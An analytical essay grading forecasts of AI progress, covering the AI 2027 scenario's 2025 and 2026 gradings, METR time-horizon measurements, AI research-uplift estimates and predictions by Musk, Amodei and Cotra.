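Musk's forecasts are easier to grade. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor grades this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would come that year or, if not, "next year for sure". One person who beats AI at one thing is enough to refute that, and Epoch AI's staff still outperform the best models at parts of their own jobs.

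The words "for sure" make the miss count more heavily against the forecast. If they mean 99%, and a sceptic gave the same event a 10% chance, the miss favours the sceptic's forecast by 90 to 1.

Taylor also collected 2025 forecasts from two co-founders of Google DeepMind, who gave later dates. Legg put a 50% chance on AGI within three years. Hassabis, the chief executive, thought it was probably three to five years away. His proposed test is whether AI can invent important scientific ideas, as Einstein did with relativity, using only what Einstein knew. Proving an existing conjecture wouldn't count, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't meet the test.

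Altman's forecast that AGI would "probably" come during the current US presidential term has no such test. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Clark sees at least a 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor before 2029. His forecast is clearer than most because it gives a probability, a date and an event, though people may still disagree about what counts as "fully".

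### Inside knowledge and incentives

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company announced it. Amodei says that in 2019 he and his colleagues expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. They were right, although his account came afterwards. Reports that AI is speeding up the companies' work have some outside support. According to ABC News' *Anthropic accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), one group found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

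But early access to a model gives company leaders only a few months' warning. It should have helped most with Amodei's forecast about code, which looked three to six months ahead and, read charitably, applied only to his own company. The date he gave was still too early. To forecast 2028, leaders mostly have to extend trends, as anyone else can.

The heads of AI companies also gain from predicting early dates, which makes their companies more attractive to investors and recruits. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published evidence that AI was speeding up its work. But in the same document, the company argued for an industry-wide pause, which is hard to explain as salesmanship alone.

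Redwood's author thought Amodei had reason to make progress look fast and his earlier predictions look right, and worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if powerful AI didn't arrive by early 2027. The author still wanted company heads to make more short-term predictions, with clear tests, and trusted precise figures in official documents much more than interview remarks.

Amodei's purchases of computing power may be a better guide to his beliefs than his statements. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt, so he was buying less. His main reason was that customers might take years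 to adopt powerful AI, but he also raised the possibility that it would arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. In the same interview, he gave even odds of powerful AI within one to three years. His caution fits that forecast much better than it fits the web page's "late 2026 or early 2027".

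## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It runs from the company's first clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 to AI that surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. The story attaches numbers to most of its steps, whereas the heads of AI companies usually give little more than a date. The team wrote it one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 scenario, but this time they also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

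### What the scenario committed to

The table lists the main commitments. "Research speed" is how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help, compared with its speed without that help. The authors call this factor uplift.

| Period | OpenBrain's newest model | Research speed | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agent-0, 10^27 FLOP | | Agents score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
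| Early 2026 | Agent-1, 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5x | OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March | 3x | AI engineers nearly match the best people |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a further 10^28 FLOP | 4x | AI fully automates coding |
| Late 2027 | Agent-4, a further 10^28 FLOP | up to 2,000x | Superintelligence |

OSWorld tests basic computer tasks, on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%. SWE-bench Verified is a checked subset of SWE-bench.

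The scenario's figures for computing power and money come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. The leading company's share would also grow, so its computing power would increase 3.4x a year. Its revenue would be $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027.

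*Comments on "AI 2027"* called the last figure implausible because OpenAI didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) had argued that OpenAI could reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. It noted that the fastest-growing companies had taken less and less time to get from $1 billion to $100 billion, and that OpenAI would continue the trend if it took four years.

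### The model behind the date

The March 2027 date is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 of these agents for every research engineer it employs, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when this would happen.

The first method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years, partly because Lifland thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones.

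They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Each gave a probability of 40% to 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The argument for it is that an AI able to plan a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month project. The choice matters a great deal, as a calculation with their median values shows:

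| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model adds about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released, and accounts for AI speeding up research in the meantime. The superhuman coder arrives in late 2027 with the shorter requirement and accelerating doublings, even without that speed-up, and in early 2029 with steady doublings.

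The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best people on those tasks, then adds time for what the tasks leave out, such as large codebases and projects with no automatic check on the result. Lifland's median estimates for these additions total about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, Jurkovic's 33 and FutureSearch's 75. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than the other two did, but they allowed much more time for working without outside feedback (18 months against Lifland's six) and for unforeseen problems (15 months against five and a half).

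### Most likely year and median year

Outside their models, Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Although FutureSearch had co-written the timelines forecast, Schwarz explained this disagreement publicly in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A note explaining this was added to the web version of the scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, in November 2025.

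Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) pointed out that writing a story by choosing the most likely next step tends to produce dates that are too early. Suppose a story has four steps, each with a two-in-three chance of taking three months and a one-in-three chance of taking nine. Choosing the likelier duration every time gives a total of 12 months, but the chance that all four steps take three months is about 20%, and the average total is 20 months. One of the scenario's authors replied that they hadn't followed the procedure that strictly, and had also tried to keep the whole course of events plausible.

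Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028 in April, and both moved their forecasts slightly earlier in August. By then they were forecasting an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone, and assuming that no government or company would slow AI down. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

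### Errors in the model and the graph

The most detailed outside criticism of the timelines model, by a blogger, focused on superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from. If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the curve would still have reached Jurkovic's requirement just seven months later than in the table. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than two years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how good AI is at the start.

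An infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself, because an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have one. But METR's data covered only a few years, and the acceleration in the data depended on a handful of recent models. The forecasters kept the superexponential option but dropped one of their arguments for it. They also accepted that removing RE-Bench from the second method might be better.

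The critic also found that a graph the authors had circulated didn't show a typical run of their model. The authors agreed, apologised, and in December 2025 replaced the curve on the scenario's website with a real trajectory from the model.

Another mistake in the code made research speed up too early. The model was supposed to raise the speed of research gradually as AI improved. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, research should have been 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. This moved the median date about nine months earlier. Lifland had already revised the two methods in May 2025 after other criticism, which moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. March 2027 was still possible in the revised model but no longer close to the middle of the distribution.

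### The February 2026 grading

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the scenario with what happened. The graders calculated a pace multiplier for each quantity. For example, if a quantity after ten months is where the scenario had it after six and a half, its multiplier is 0.65. The overall result was also roughly 0.65.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
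|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | Model trajectory with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | | 1.04 |
| The same | Curve in the original graph | | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
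| Uplift | | | 0.17 |

The AI 2027 forecast started from a best SWE-bench score of 72%, and by mid-2025 AI had made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the forecast for mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* is more favorable, putting Claude Sonnet 4.5 only three points short in late September. That score came from trying each problem many times in parallel and choosing the best attempt. Some readers doubted that it should count, because enough attempts could cost more than paying a person.

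The same time-horizon measurements were on schedule when graded against the model, and a third too slow when graded against the mistaken graph. The grade against the graph is the fairer one for what AI 2027 showed the public. The grade against the model is a better test of the model, but it uses a trajectory that the forecasters selected because it reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The figure for uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, was only 0.17, mostly because of the starting point. When the authors wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 after a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, uplift had risen to about where they had thought it was at the start. Kokotajlo said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts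 that the line had roughly the expected slope but started lower. The AI Futures Project has said that this arguably makes the grade too harsh. A reader planning around the scenario's dates would still have been misled, because the plot depends on the level of uplift rather than on its change since April 2025.

Dean's totals for computing power held up very well. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and companies had bought about 20 million. The scenario gave OpenBrain 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity that year at 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, against his forecast of $14 billion.

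The largest training run was the exception. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more training compute than GPT-4.5 did, though they were very unsure. Later estimates also fall short of the scenario, which had a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. Rough estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, both released later that year, are around 10^27 FLOP, which the scenario's Agent-0 had reached by May 2025. Companies had the computing power the scenario predicted but used less of it on any one final run.

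Most of AI 2027's qualitative claims about 2025 were right, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Many were also easy to predict, as the graders admitted of some. The graders had expected OpenBrain to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but they put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

### How the grouping changes the result

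The figure of 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. Seven of the 15 quantities they graded concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean multiplier of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The graders instead averaged within categories before combining them, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66.

Weighting categories equally, instead of items, can lower the total by giving high-scoring compute items less weight. As a hypothetical example, suppose the seven compute items average 0.9 and all 15 items average 0.75. The other eight then average about 0.62. If compute is one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four average 0.62, the total falls to about 0.68.

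The graders preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computation can do, and they can observe that more directly. This is a good reason, and the choice made their own forecast look worse. But any choice of categories is partly arbitrary, and 0.58 and 0.84 lead to quite different dates. Dividing the predicted number of months between publication and an event by the multiplier gives the adjusted number. At 0.65, an event predicted for 21 months after publication would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months.

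| Multiplier | Agent-2 triples research speed (21 months ahead in the scenario) | Superhuman coder (23 months ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | August 2028 |

The graders applied the 0.65 multiplier to all of 2027 in the scenario, when AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, which moved that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also didn't believe that whatever has slowed progress so far will slow it by the same factor later, as using a constant multiplier implies.

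### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The two gradings didn't cover the same predictions, so the rise isn't a clean measure of acceleration. In August the graders:

- dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench
- dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well
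- left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data
- estimated uplift separately for public models and for those used inside companies, where they had earlier graded one estimate against both predictions

Dropping old items makes sense for measuring the current pace, because newer figures replace them, but it makes less sense for judging the authors' accuracy, because a missed forecast is still a miss. Part of the improvement was real, though. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February, and valuations had caught up. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $900 billion valuation that spring.

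The graders thought the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but not the next one, "China Wakes Up". In that chapter, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, merges the leading companies' work and sends over 80% of new chips to one giant site beside a nuclear power plant. By August the graders had seen no sign of this. Two background details were more accurate. The story has a six-month gap between Chinese and American models, and the graders found a gap of about seven months. They also still considered its figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power reasonable.

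They also doubted that American companies had reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain by then. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

Hacking ability, however, arrived earlier than the scenario predicted. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In the scenario, that kind of ability first appears in early 2027, with Agent-2.

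### What falls due at the end of December 2026

Several of the scenario's figures are for the end of 2026, and the evidence so far varies a lot between them.

| Quantity | Scenario | Latest evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $35 billion in the spring, growing fast | Probably met |
| Its valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion in early December | Close |
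| Its spending on computing in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned | Exceeded |
| Its power capacity | 6 GW | 5 to 6 GW forecast | About right |
| Uplift | 1.9x | About 2x for coding alone | Probably missed |
| 80% time horizon | About three work weeks | Less than 27 hours | Almost certainly missed |

OpenAI's revenue is well short of Dean's projections, which used the company as the model for OpenBrain. PitchBook's *OpenAI Waiting for 1 Trillion* (2026) put its annualised net revenue at about $25 billion in July. Anthropic has grown much faster. The June 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts cites $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic in the spring. A slightly later estimate on Second Thoughts puts the two companies' combined revenue at $60 billion, which leaves around $35 billion for Anthropic. After several years of growing tenfold a year, Anthropic then needed to grow only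 about 1.6x by December to match the projection.

The authors have published several versions of this forecast. The February grading uses a rate of $55 billion, while Dean's text uses $50 billion at the end of the year. For revenue over the whole of 2026, his table has $45 billion and the scenario's website has $35 billion. These differences could decide a close case, so a judge should choose one figure before the results come in.

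**Valuation.** Anthropic went public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December, the share price reported by Fortune implied a value of about $2.2 trillion, a little below the $2.5 trillion in the February grading and well below the $3 trillion that Lifland later read off the scenario for December. AI shares have been volatile enough that this result could change within weeks.

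OpenAI's president, Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026.

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. He treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value, while a survey of Anthropic's staff had given 4x. The scenario's 1.9x is for all algorithmic research, which also depends on choosing good experiments and having enough chips to run them. Doubling the speed of coding therefore less than doubles the speed of research, so the overall speedup was probably below the forecast.

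METR reported on 20 November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, on a new and harder set of tasks. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so three work weeks (120 hours) is at least four times the public models' 80% horizon, and probably much more.

The 80% horizon was on pace in February, but this is weak evidence that the scenario's curve is right, because an accelerating curve predicts modest gains at first and much larger ones later. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours in April. Reaching 120 hours, or three weeks of work, by the end of December would take more than five doublings at less than two months each. In the authors' newer model, a trajectory as fast as the scenario's reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026, roughly 17 times the 120-hour figure.

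### Whether a pace multiplier tests the scenario

The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are "roughly on track" and then moving the remaining dates. Under this method, any multiplier above zero gives the remaining events new dates. A multiplier of 0.3 moves the superhuman coder to September 2031, and 0.1 moves it to 2044. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so neither date would refute his forecast.

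As part of their method, the graders ask whether events are going in a different direction altogether, but they never set a threshold for deciding this. The spread between quantities would be a better basis for one than the average. If events were following the scenario more slowly, every quantity should lag by about the same factor. In February, the multipliers ranged from 0.17 for uplift to above 1 for revenue. Even excluding uplift because of the problem with its starting point, valuation was at 0.44 while revenue was ahead of the scenario.

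Rescheduling the scenario and grading it give different answers on China. The scenario has the government take over Chinese AI research about 15 months in. At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, the takeover would be due in December 2026, and at 0.65 times, in March 2027. The graders still counted it as a miss in August, probably rightly, because later SWE-bench scores needn't delay a decision by the Chinese leadership.

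Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence for the most important part of the story. AI 2027 says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that uncertainty grows sharply after that, when AI begins to speed up its own development. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a huge jump, and argued that getting the first right doesn't imply the second. Lifland thinks evidence about the jump will appear beforehand but will be hard to interpret. He and his colleagues expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

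Readers can test the scenario by fixing the multiplier now. At 0.65, uplift should reach 1.9x by December 2027 and a superhuman coder should exist by March 2028. If uplift is still below 1.5x in December 2027, a level the scenario reaches in early 2026, uplift's multiplier would be about 0.3 or less after 32 months. It would then be reasonable to call the scenario's central mechanism wrong, even if the data centres and the revenue had arrived on time, because AI would be adding too little to its own development to produce the jump.

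## Yearly indicators drawn from long-range forecasts

A forecast for 2028 or 2045 gives readers little to check next year unless its author also says what should happen on the way. An author can work this out in four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that people can already measure, such as a company's revenue or the length of the tasks AI can do.
2. State the value it will have when the milestone arrives.
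3. Estimate how fast it is growing.
4. Calculate its value a year from now.

If the quantity grows exponentially, the date of the milestone follows from the same arrival-time formula as for effective compute, and next year's value is:

value in a year = value now × 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Any of the four steps can go wrong. Revenue can rise because a company raises its prices, without AI getting any closer to the milestone. The indicator's value at the milestone is often a guess. For the same superhuman coder, Lifland chose a required time horizon of ten years and Jurkovic chose six weeks.

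The growth rate depends on the period the author picks. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised 8,400% over five and a half months. At that rate, the company's revenue would equal world output in early 2028. A forecast of next year's value is also useful only if someone can still measure that value, which has become a problem for the best-known indicator.

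### METR's time horizons

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on software tasks of different lengths:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works alone. The 50% is an average across such tasks, and the success rate can differ from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

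| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024, then began growing faster. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the new rate at 10x a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth hadn't slowed by 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also 10x a year. If that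 rate continues, the horizon will be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027.

METR may struggle to check that figure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and for some long tasks METR had only an estimate of how long a person would need. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

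The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error would shift the date at which any given horizon is reached by about four months.

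However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so the shape of a curve can reflect the scale used as much as AI's progress.

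It is also unclear what the horizon means for very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a team can and should divide a year-long project into parts, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people. An AI that reliably did two-week tasks might then manage a project of any length by dividing it up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

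### Clean tasks and real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while real work is messier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That puts their 50% horizon on such work at around three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours METR measured. Results varied a lot with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models.

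The gap looks wider at a higher success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's graph, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the extrapolated horizon at 133 times OpenAI's, but that ratio relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that he infers from other benchmarks, and METR's own measurements only just reach that level at 50%. The gap is about fifteenfold when OpenAI's figure is compared with the roughly three hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview at 80%. Some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assigned may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is too large to treat METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over.

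### The uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its main indicator to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Its milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1x means no gain. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the automated coder milestone. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

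| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder | Uplift in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 | 1.2x |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 | 2.1x |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 | 6.3x |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 | 17x |

Starting from an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x delays the milestone by a year. Changing the required uplift matters less, since the project's full model puts it at 32x, which would add less than four months. This is the main advantage of uplift over time horizons, for which the forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of about 80. The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. With a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of ten months moves the milestone to early 2030.

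The model's weakest assumption is that the gain keeps doubling at the same rate until uplift reaches 20x. If people still had to do a tenth of the original coding work at their old speed, uplift could never exceed 10x, however fast the AI was. To reach 20x, AI would have to take over at least 95% of the work, and the last few percent may be the hardest.

### How much AI speeds up the work

METR's randomised trials are the most rigorous evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had saved them 20% of their time. A later trial found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought that figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to join a trial that might require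 them to work without it.

Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. Average self-reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Respondents have to guess how much they would have done without AI, and the first METR trial showed how badly people can misjudge this. If staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor in every survey, only the level is wrong, but if they became more enthusiastic between surveys, the doubling time is wrong too. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview had been ahead of the usual trend. He then lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

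In November METR published a different kind of evidence, based on eleven weeks its staff had spent at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

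The estimate warrants caution because other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1x and 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4x. The benchmarks also mostly cover well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

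Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could have meant anything from 1.1x to 1.9x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI help doesn't directly increase. If compute accounted for half of normal progress, research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce that overall speedup. On this measure, the forecasters judged that events were five months ahead of AI 2027.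 Based on the August estimates, AI 2027's uplift figure for December had looked like it would probably be missed.

All of the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. This is a big change to base mainly on one heavily redacted report. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be only 1.24x.

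### Three methods, one date

In August the AI Futures Project also estimated when the automated coder would arrive, once from revenue and once from time horizons. The revenue estimate uses the finding that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess what that company's annualised revenue will be when the automated coder arrives.

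Nobody has a good way to guess how much revenue AI will bring in when it no longer needs programmers. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May. If it grows 6x a year, which is in the middle of the forecasters' range, it will reach $1 trillion around the start of 2028 and $5 trillion around the end of that year. Revenue could reach either level while AI still needs programmers, or AI could stop needing them when revenue is much lower.

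The time-horizon version gives a wider range of dates. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches six weeks of work in November 2027 and ten years of work in September 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic set those requirements at an 80% success rate, so the correct dates under this method would be later. Growth might also speed up, but the forecasters disagree strongly about that.

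Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, which makes the agreement stronger evidence. But he chose all the inputs himself, and someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 will tend to find values that lead to that date plausible. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have done this unconsciously, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute, so if it grows more slowly than forecast, all three dates move.

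By November, it was clear that the agreement had given little protection. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the full model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7x or more by then. The forecasters' new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for replacing researchers. The latest date comes from extrapolating staff reports of uplift, which is the method closest to August's simple model.

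### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest time horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because recent growth had been faster.

By March, Cotra thought her January median was much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The best figure METR had reported by late November was 27 hours, so her January median was nearly exact and her March revision looks far too high. However, METR changed its tasks in between, and the models might have done better on the kind Cotra had in mind. In a rough poll, about a dozen METR staff had given a 68% chance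 of more than 16 hours by the end of the year and a 29% chance of more than 32.

Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored these forecasts as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Field | 80% chance | August | 20% chance | August |
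|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
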